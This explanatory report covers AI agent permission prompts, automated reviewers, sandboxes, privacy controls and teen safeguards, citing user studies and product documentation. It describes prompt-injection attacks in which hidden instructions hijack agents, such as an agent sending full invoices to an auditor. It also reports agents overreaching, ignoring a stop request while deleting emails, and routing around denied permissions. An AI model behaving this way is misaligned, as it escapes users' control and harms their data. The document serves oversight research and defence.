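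The testers were also worst at catching the commands that the classifier missed, blocking only 5% of them compared with 15% of the commands it caught. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. The second layer therefore added less protection than its own success rate would suggest, as happens when a trained model and a guardrail share a weakness.

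Letting people overrule the classifier could be less safe than letting it block commands. If it had only warned the testers, and they had made the same decisions as in the study, 800 of the 937 commands it caught would still have run. A rare, specific warning might make people more careful than a routine prompt does, but the experiment did not test this.

Attention seemed to fall as sessions went on. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain all the missed commands, since testers approved about 83% of them even early in a session.

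Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial workspace with none of their own projects at risk, although they knew they were being evaluated. The experiment used only dangerous commands, so it did not measure the classifier's false positives.

### What automated review misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that measure for an earlier version. Among 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Such a mistake usually causes little disruption, because the agent gets the reason for the block and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

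The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification cannot influence the decision. OpenAI also separates the two roles in Codex, using a second agent to judge requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI explains that training the main agent to finish the task creates pressure to treat approval as another obstacle.

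The earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might take a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, a question the user could have settled in seconds. Anthropic acknowledges that automated review may be a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and does not recommend relying on it alone for critical systems.

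Data from real use also favour automated review. Anthropic examined coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. These data are weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they did, and because an AI model graded the harm.

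Testing agents with attacks makes it easier to separate the reviewer's effect from the model's. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, hid malicious instructions in material that the agents read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models with automated review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without it, so the models were resisting almost every attack on their own. Automated review made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with automated review. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

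Automated review is now spreading beyond programmers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make automated review the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. All of the data cited above come from coding, so they do not show how well an automated reviewer judges a request to share medical records.

### Rules that users write in advance

Standing rules are another way to reduce prompts, and they leave the decision with the user. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested them on 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering emails and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond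 what the user had asked for.

One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
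|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review, then approval | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point difference from automated review was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

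The rules protected people so little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which meant the agent still prompted them each time. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The group with rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. If the group with rules had also approved only 40%, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, roughly the same as the other group. Choosing "ask" therefore does not explain why the rules did worse than asking about every action.

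Part of the gap probably arose because the strictest people had chosen "never" and so saw no prompt. But 31 of the 35 people with rules saw a prompt about buying $12 travel insurance, and 19 of them approved it, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that approved each action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already protected themselves, though Yan's study cannot establish the reason. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

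Users may also have welcomed some of the "overreach". Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked it to. Reading the user's bank transactions is harder to excuse, but 65% of those with rules who saw that prompt approved it. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked all such actions without stopping any necessary ones, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They had to choose before seeing what the agent would do, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious option.

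More specific rules might make people more willing to grant lasting permissions. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, which offers choices such as "always allow searches in this folder", and compared it with ordinary permission prompts in a study of 16 people. Participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones with the ordinary prompts. In 50 real agent sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 occasions when an agent exceeded the permitted limits. For the woman with high potassium, a useful rule might be "share test results with my own clinic, and ask about anyone else".

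### Prompts that show the consequences

An approval prompt usually shows only the next action, which can look harmless even when it completes something the user forbade. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the prompt shows that the file contains the full invoices.

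Their Cumulative Consent Ledger is a prompt that brings together the relevant history. It shows the user's original restriction, the exact action, and the combined effect: the attachment was built from raw invoice data, and sending it would transfer that file to the auditor. The user can open the records behind this statement. The prompt does not indicate whether the action breaks the restriction.

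Eighty volunteers, 20 for each kind of prompt, made 12 decisions each, for a total of 960. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Plus exact technical details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Plus user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
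| Ledger with linked evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw the ledger approved less than half as many unsafe requests as people who saw the short description, but they took twice as long. Most of the improvement came with the extra information in the full log. The ledger arranged the same facts better, but it is uncertain whether this reduced unsafe approvals further. After adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the full log, but the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

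The ledger also seemed to fail on some of the hardest cases. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they used the ledger or the log. The researchers wrote accurate statements for every request in the study, but a real product would need software to detect the violations, and that software caught 89% of them in a separate test. A user might trust a confident but wrong summary more than a plain prompt.

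The extra time matters more when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unsafe, and the ledger reduces the chance of approving it from 55% to 24%. Spending 17 more seconds on each of the 1,000 requests takes 4.7 hours and prevents about 0.3 unsafe approvals, or roughly 15 hours for each one prevented. If an automatic filter first narrowed the 1,000 requests down to 10, including the unsafe one, the extra time per prevented approval would fall to about nine minutes. These estimates assume that people stay equally alert throughout, which becomes less plausible as the number of requests grows.

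*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer's attention as limited. If every routine prompt uses up some of that attention, a product that asks about 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that asks about five, because the reviewer has less left for the dangerous request. In Turan's model, the safest agent asks about only some actions. Choosing which ones is difficult, since people who rated the risk of 125 agent actions agreed with one another only moderately.

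### Why the studies disagree about human review

The share of dangerous or unwanted actions that people blocked ranges from 14% to 76% across these studies.

| Study and prompt | Participants | Bad requests | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, command prompt | Professional testers | One per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Unpaid volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
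| Yan, approval of each action | People outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked evidence | Unpaid volunteers | 6 of 12 | 76% |

Workload is probably an important reason. Anthropic's testers had a coding job to finish, and some had answered more than 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared. In the other two studies, participants only had to judge the agent's actions, and they finished after 12 or 18. Bad requests were also common in those studies, so participants had good reason to keep looking for them. Real users see bad requests far less often, so Anthropic's setup is more realistic in this respect.

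The prompts also differed in content. Yan described every action in everyday language, including any recipient or amount of money, while Anthropic's testers had to interpret a computer command. The short descriptions in the ledger study were also easy to read, but people still approved more than half of the unsafe requests because the descriptions left out facts they needed. A prompt therefore has to be both understandable and complete.

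The mistakes also differed in seriousness. Approving an unwanted $25 lounge pass is a matter of taste, whereas Anthropic's commands were meant to be clearly dangerous. One might expect people to block dangerous commands more often, which makes the testers' low score more striking. But none of the participants risked their own files or money, and real stakes could change their behaviour. No study varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

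Another difference is that Anthropic's automated reviewer could block an action by itself, while Yan's could only refer it to the user. Yan's reviewer referred all seven overreach actions, but people approved 46% of those prompts, so the failures came from users' approvals, not from missed detection.

These results favour asking people to make fewer decisions and choosing ones that depend on their wishes. An automated reviewer can block an obviously destructive command, but it cannot determine whether the woman wants her new clinic to see her old psychiatric records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests grouping decisions by having the user review all the changes together after the agent finishes a logical unit of work. This is safe only if nothing irreversible has happened before the review.

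### Sandboxes, stop buttons and undo

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do without requiring the user to judge each action. If the agent can reach only a copy of the woman's medical folder, it cannot delete the original. But Zhong and colleagues linked 41 of their 290 reports to sandboxes that did not fit the work. Some blocked legitimate tasks, such as running a program's tests, and the product then asked to repeat the task outside the sandbox. After enough of these requests, people turned the sandbox off. Even with the sandbox on, an agent can delete or leak whatever is inside it.

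A user can stop an agent only if they are watching it and the command takes effect. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. An instruction typed into the chat is more text for the model to interpret, so a reliable stop button has to cut off the agent's access from outside the model.

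An agent that is refused one action may pursue the same result another way. When one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees denied several of Codex's requests, it stopped asking and continued by another route. He could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had set. The researchers want products to distinguish "do not read my password file" from "do not attempt anything that needs my password". Claude Code already supports firm prohibitions on particular tools. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, its "deny" rules apply even in the mode that skips permission checks.

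Undo lets people correct mistakes they failed to prevent. Among the incidents and attacks whose reversibility Zhong and colleagues could judge, 31% were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort to reverse, and 40% caused at least some permanent loss.

To improve those odds, the team built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. It saves a snapshot after each command, so the agent can go back a step if it notices a mistake. It also asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a password.

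The researchers gave agents using YoloFS 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and interrupted the user less. But the final review still depends on a person, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study often missed mistakes that no test had flagged.

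For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel before the agent proceeds. Undo can't help once the agent has sent the woman's results to the wrong clinic, so for a message to the clinic, the agent can prepare a draft and let her send it.

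## What do privacy and memory settings let users control?

Privacy and memory settings let users limit what an AI product keeps about them and how the company uses it. Most settings cover only one copy or one use of the data, so deleting a chat can leave a memory or an uploaded file behind. Users also misread some of these controls, and in 2025 some ChatGPT and Meta AI users published private conversations by mistake.

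### What each control does to the data

Suppose the woman with high potassium uploads her blood test to a chatbot and discusses it. The company may store the conversation, the file and a remembered fact such as "has high potassium", and may train later models on what she wrote.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a chat | Removes the conversation from her history and later from the company's systems | Memories and files that the product saved separately |
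| Temporary chat | Keeps a conversation out of her history, the product's memory and training | A copy that the company holds for a limited time |
| Viewing and erasing memory | Lets her correct or remove remembered facts | The chats that the facts came from |
| Refusing use for training | Stops the company from training models on her new chats | Her saved chats, and any model already trained on older ones |
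| Local processing | Runs the model on her own device | Anything the app stores on that device |
| Sharing controls | Determine who can open a conversation | Copies that other people have already made |

Local processing gives the strongest privacy protection because a company cannot train on text it never receives, but it does not protect against someone who picks up the user's unlocked phone.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user who wants to erase a fact from ChatGPT may have to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, then remove it from any saved files and connected apps. ChatGPT's summary of what it remembers may omit details it can still use. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT bring the subject up less but deletes nothing.

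A temporary chat can draw on existing memories. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that users must choose "Unpersonalized" before their first message to prevent this. If they later save the chat, it becomes an ordinary one that can be used for memory and training, depending on their settings.

### How long ChatGPT and Gemini keep data

The retention periods below apply to personal accounts and come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which Google updated in October 2026.

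| Data | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Until the user deletes it | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chat | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to three years if a human reviewer has seen it |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | 72 hours |
| New chat with training turned off | Until the user deletes it | 72 hours |

OpenAI's exceptions to deletion cover chats it has already separated from the user's identity and those it must keep for security or legal reasons. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so deleting the account's activity does not remove those chats.

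ChatGPT has a separate switch for training, so users can refuse training and keep their history (see the last row of the table). Gemini combines the two in a setting called "Keep activity", so users can't keep a lasting history and also withhold it from training. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* points out that with the setting off, someone researching a health concern would lose the conversation after 72 hours without a reply. Turning the setting off also disconnects some apps, including Google Workspace.

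Sending feedback can partly undo a user's privacy settings. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* warns that clicking thumbs up or thumbs down may allow the entire conversation to be used for training, even if the user has opted out. With Keep activity off, feedback to Google can still include the last 24 hours of chats, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years. A user who reports a wrong dose in an answer could therefore share far more than that answer.

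Other companies have similar exceptions. Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my data?* to delete a chat from its storage within 30 days of the user's request, but it may keep de-identified training data for up to five years and chats flagged for breaking its rules for up to two years.

Courts can extend these retention periods. After The New York Times sued OpenAI and demanded data, OpenAI told users that it could keep deleted chats for more than 30 days if it had to for legal or security reasons. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) notes that courts have already overridden users' privacy settings.

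### Memories that users did not request

ChatGPT has saved most of its memories without users asking it to. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined histories donated by 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that 95% of 7,051 memory entries followed a message with no detectable request to remember anything. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same for 96% of 2,050 entries from a smaller group of users, mostly in Europe and the United States.

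Both teams looked for words such as "remember" and "save", so they would have missed requests phrased in other ways. Users may also have welcomed memories they never requested, and according to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT could save useful details without being asked.

Storing health information is harder to justify, because the same documentation indicated that ChatGPT would not proactively remember sensitive details. Dash and colleagues still found health information in the ChatGPT memories of 35% of participants. They used an AI model to classify the memories, and it agreed with human coders only 74% of the time.

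Both studies examined ChatGPT's older memory system, which saves separate entries. The newer system continually updates a broader summary, so the 95% figure does not apply to it.

### Nine controls compared

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, tested how people regard such settings. They identified nine controls by examining 87 chatbot apps, then recruited 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Participants imagined discussing anxiety, depression or a relationship problem with a chatbot that offered one of the controls. Each participant judged four of the nine controls.

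Participants rated each control on seven-point scales for how it would change their willingness to use the chatbot, their sense of protection and the help they expected from the chatbot. The table gives odds ratios relative to deleting a conversation. A ratio of 0.5 means the odds of a higher rating were half those for deletion.

| Control | Willingness | Protection | Expected help |
|---|---|---|---|
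| Delete account and data | 1.07* | 1.11* | 0.74* |
| Anonymous chat (not saved to history) | 0.71* | 0.62 | 0.81* |
| Use without logging in | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Sharing controls | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Memory switch | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.93* |
| Extra login step | 0.40 | 1.05* | 0.57 |
| Refusing use for training | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Local processing | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from deleting a conversation.

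A low ratio does not establish that a control put people off. They may have welcomed it, but less than they welcomed deletion.

Participants were least willing to use local processing and training opt-outs, which prevent a use of the data before it happens. Kwesi and colleagues attribute this largely to misunderstanding. Of the roughly 157 people who rated local processing, 33 expressed confusion about it in written comments. Some thought it made the chatbot faster or let them continue a conversation on another device. Others wondered whether training affected only their own chatbot or everyone's. The researchers excluded people who failed at least two questions about what the controls did, so confusion may be more common among ordinary users.

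Misunderstanding is only part of the explanation. Some people had not considered that their data might be used for training until they were offered the chance to refuse, and 24 people who understood this use objected to giving a company valuable material for free.

People understood deletion better but did not fully trust it. Across all the controls, 121 participants (34%) doubted that the settings would work as promised, and 59 thought that no control could give meaningful protection. One said that deleting a Facebook account doesn't make the company delete its own copy. This doubt is partly justified, because the retention rules above let companies keep a deleted chat for weeks or, in some cases, years.

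The extra login step was multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message. Participants considered it as protective as deletion but were less willing to use a chatbot that had it. Twenty-two mentioned the added effort, one of whom said that logging in takes more energy when a person is depressed. Another participant feared that it would tie the conversation to their legal identity, so inconvenience may not explain all the reluctance. However, 109 viewed the step favourably, often because it would keep out a partner or relative with access to their phone.

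The study measured reactions to imagined products. It did not observe anyone in distress trying to log in, or compare what people disclosed with and without a control.

### Two sharing mistakes in 2025

When ChatGPT users created a public link to a conversation in mid-2025, they saw an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". Smaller text underneath read "Allows it to be shown in web searches". Ticking the box let strangers find the conversation through search engines. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Fast Company had found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's results.

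Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*, argues that the dialog's wording required users to know too much. They had to understand that "web searches" meant public search engines, and that a link intended for a friend could become available to anyone. Many people also click through dialogs without reading them. Since hardly anyone would want a private chat to appear in Google, some users may have assumed that the checkbox could not mean that.

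Some of the 4,500 conversations may have been public on purpose, so the count does not show how many were shared by mistake. OpenAI still concluded that the feature gave people too many chances to share things accidentally and removed it on 31 July.

Meta's AI app had a public Discover feed of users' conversations. Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (June 2025) described medical details, confessions and legal problems in the feed. Users had to tap "Share" and then post a conversation for it to appear, but some seemed to think "Share" would save it privately.

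Meta kept the feed and added a warning that began "Prompts you post are public and visible to everyone". Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* reported that the warning seemed to appear only the first time someone shared. The feed also appeared to show fewer text conversations afterwards. By early July, the Mozilla Foundation's petition *Meta: Help Users Stop Accidentally Sharing Private AI Chats* described the mandatory warning as brief and asked Meta to make it permanent, notify people who had already posted, and explain how to delete the posts.

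In August, Willison thought Meta's sharing options were clearly worded, though he noted that Meta might have changed the wording recently. He still expected some of Meta's millions of users to tap the wrong button. OpenAI's remedy of removing its checkbox was more reliable, but it also took the feature away from people who wanted it.

### The force of defaults

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI and Microsoft could train on chats by default but let users opt out. Anthropic had required users to opt in, but in August 2025 it announced a switch to an opt-out system. Existing users had until 8 October to choose, after which they had to make a selection to continue using Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

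Few figures show how many people change these settings. Among the participants whom Kwesi and colleagues asked about each control, 14% said they had opted out of AI training for their emotional conversations, 4% said they had used local processing, and 46% said they had deleted a conversation. These percentages rely on memory and come from people who discuss unusually private matters.

Suppose a company has a million users and 14% of them change the training setting. If training is on by default, the company can use chats from 860,000 people. If it is off by default, the company can use chats from only 140,000. Users have the same choice in both cases, but those who never open the menu keep the default. Real opt-in and opt-out rates could differ.

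Users may leave a default setting unchanged without accepting it. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use an imitation of ChatGPT. In the first session, the students concentrated on their tasks and showed limited concern for privacy. In the second, when they tried to send sensitive information, a panel warned them about it and offered shortcuts to the training and memory settings. The students became more aware of the option to refuse training and used it more. The shortcuts may not explain the whole change, because the panel also included a warning and always came in the second session.

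### When a choice gives control

Offering choices helps because people want different things, and a single rule would disappoint some of them. In the nine-control study, 114 participants valued a chatbot that remembered their history, while 16 said they could speak more freely if it forgot.

A choice gives users control only if they can predict what it will do and accept the consequences. The users who thought Meta's "Share" button saved a chat privately made it public instead. Gemini users can predict what turning off Keep activity will do, but they have to give up their history to refuse training.

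A privacy setting can increase exposure by encouraging people to reveal more. In the nine-control study, 116 people said that privacy controls, especially deletion, would let them be more open, but Kwesi and colleagues did not measure whether participants would disclose more in practice. If the woman describes her psychiatric history because she plans to delete the chat later, and a reviewer reads it first, the delete button has led her to expose information she would otherwise have withheld. Earlier researchers called this effect the control paradox.

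They recommend describing settings by their results, for example "Your conversations never leave your device" instead of "local-only processing". They also suggest showing users what data exists before and after a deletion. They tested neither idea in their study, and the second would still depend on the company's account of what it had erased. Users cannot inspect the company's servers, so they would need an independent audit to confirm the deletion.

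## Do safeguards for teenagers and people in crisis work?

Adults choose their own privacy settings, but for teenagers the company makes many of the choices or leaves them to a parent. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, works this way. When testers posed as teenagers in crisis, it rarely gave dangerous advice. It was much less reliable at directing them to help, alerting their parents, or detecting a minor who had registered as an adult.

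### From a message to a parent's phone

Suppose the woman with high potassium has a 15-year-old daughter, who writes to ChatGPT that she wants to die. To protect her, the product has to recognise that she is a minor and in danger. It then has to answer differently, for instance by refusing to discuss suicide methods, and offer help she can use, such as a crisis line. If the company has promised to alert her mother, the alert has to arrive in time. A failure at an early step can stop later ones from working. If the daughter registered as an adult and never linked her account to her mother's, her mother gets no alert, however well the system detects suicidal messages.

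In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promises that the teen version will start automatically when users give an age between 13 and 17 or when its system estimates that they are under 18. The table lists the teen version's main safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|
| Age prediction | Estimates from account data and behaviour whether a user is a minor |
| Linked accounts | Let a parent manage some of the teenager's settings |
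| Quiet Hours | Close the app at times the parent chooses |
| Break reminders | Suggest stepping away during long use |
| Crisis referral | Points a person in danger to a hotline, a professional or medical care |
| Parent alert | Notifies a linked parent of a possible crisis |
| Limits on friend-like talk | Instruct the model not to use romantic language, encourage dependence or imply that it has feelings |

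A parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that the parent cannot read the teenager's conversations and that either can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, the parent gets a notification, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025).

### The October 2026 assessment

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) is the most detailed public test of these features. The Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns for children's safety online. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, mostly on accounts registered to 13- to 17-year-olds. They ran about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. They repeated the same prompts after the launch to look for changes.

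The Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off the product until it can offer them a safe version.

AsiaOne's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) acknowledges industry funding but states that the Institute alone controls its results. OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the rating. The Institute has reason to be lenient because of its funding and severe because of its campaigning.

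OpenAI disputes the findings. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company welcomes independent evaluation but does not believe the tests accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. It raised specific objections to the tests of age prediction, parent alerts, crisis referrals and study controls.

The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen version may not have caused every difference in the before-and-after comparison. The Institute also did not calculate how often its raters agreed.

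### Recognising a minor

OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals its system uses, including the topics people discuss, when they are active and the age of the account. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* also lists the user's stated age. An adult whom the system places in the teen version can keep using that version or verify their age through Persona, an outside company that may ask for a live selfie or government ID. Persona deletes these within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the selfie or ID.

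Testers tried to trigger the system on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days and more than 160 chats, they sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. They also wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that the company deliberately requires several signals. In the meantime, it gives users extra content protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. The seven-day test therefore shows that a 13-year-old who registers as an adult can go a week without the full protections, but not that the accounts would never have moved to the teen version. A parent who saw ChatGPT mention the child's age might also wrongly assume that the teen version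 was on.

A single statement such as "I am 13" is not a reliable sign of a user's age, since a novelist or a parent asking on a child's behalf might write it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teen version after the system misjudged their age.

As with guardrails, even a fairly accurate system would make many such mistakes. Suppose minors hold 50,000 of a million accounts registered to adults. If the system detects 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 2% of the adults, it moves 40,000 minors and 19,000 adults, so almost a third of the people it moves are adults. Those adults lose access to some content and may have to show their face or an ID to get it back. The 10,000 minors it misses keep the adult version. The Institute says OpenAI has published no data on individual safety features that would let outsiders check its claims,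 so the real error rates are unknown.

### Alerts to parents

To find out what triggers an alert, testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each one to a parent account before starting a conversation. They posed as four invented teenagers, one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them included explicit disclosures, but none produced an alert.

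OpenAI's main objection is that the accounts were not fully linked during the test. Its spokesperson Eric Porterfield said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that the researchers "didn't wait long enough". Linking can take several hours because OpenAI checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a child to the wrong adult. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that once accounts are linked, the company aims to send alerts in under an hour.

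OpenAI told the Institute about the delay of roughly three hours only when OpenAI reviewed the draft, and later added the requirement to a help page. The Institute checked its accounts again and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It kept its conclusion but did not publish how many accounts were in each group.

The strength of the test's evidence depends on the missing number of working accounts. With 13, the absence of any alert would be good evidence that the chance of an alert was below about 21% per conversation, but with only four, the chance could have been as high as 53%. Even 53% would be poor for conversations this explicit.

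Accounts that testers had used for weeks did produce alerts. Before the launch, testers used one such account to send 541 prompts that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need a crisis resource. The parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious message and the other three days after. After the launch, testers sent 251 such prompts from another account, which produced two alerts, both within an hour of the start of testing on those subjects. Alerts therefore seem to arrive faster than before. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that they took 24 hours or more in November 2025.

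The system sent only two alerts for 251 serious prompts, less than 1%, but it may have detected a larger share of the crises. One alert may be enough for a parent to act, and a parent who received 251 in a month might stop reading them. But neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and no more followed when the crisis messages continued, so a parent could not tell whether the danger had passed.

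The Institute infers that alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of one message. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose suicidal thoughts for the first time without triggering an alert. The evidence fits this explanation, but the testers did not test it directly by using an account with months of ordinary use.

Alerts also do nothing for families who have not linked their accounts. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* (Torney and Radesky, Common Sense Media) argues that parental controls on social media fail most families because people do not understand or adopt them. It lists the number of linked ChatGPT accounts as still unknown in August 2026. If one teenager in ten had a linked account, even a perfect alert system would miss nine in ten of those in danger.

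### Crisis referrals

Chatbots used to fail more obviously. CBS News reported in 2025 that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had classified more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT test responses as dangerous. Some contained personalised plans for self-injury or extreme diets. In the 2026 tests, ChatGPT generally refused to give such instructions, and the main weakness was what it offered instead.

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT's answers to those 201 prompts, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds, included each kind of help.

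| Included in the answer | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the three above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The Institute found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals, meaning that 26% of its answers included no hotline, professional or medical resource. The figure before the launch was 23%, a difference of about six answers, which could be chance. An answer that only urged the teenager to tell her mother counted as a miss, although that would be a useful first step for some teenagers.

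The drop in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression, and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, where a hotline matters most. It rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which needed one, according to the psychiatrists. ChatGPT therefore matched help to need poorly, and adding more referrals would not fix that.

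The answers also became about half as long, which might help a distressed reader, but their vocabulary became harder. The average reading level on the same prompts rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade, two school years above a typical 13-year-old. Before the launch, nearly all answers to the 201 serious prompts included a question, often one that checked whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but only 13% included a question afterwards. Without a question about whether someone has already taken pills, there is less basis for deciding whether to recommend an ambulance.

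The clinicians who reviewed the advice considered much of it sound, and some of it better than before. When a tester posing as a 13-year-old described symptoms of an eating disorder, ChatGPT refused to suggest a minimum number of calories, identified signs of physical danger, and repeatedly advised her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician.

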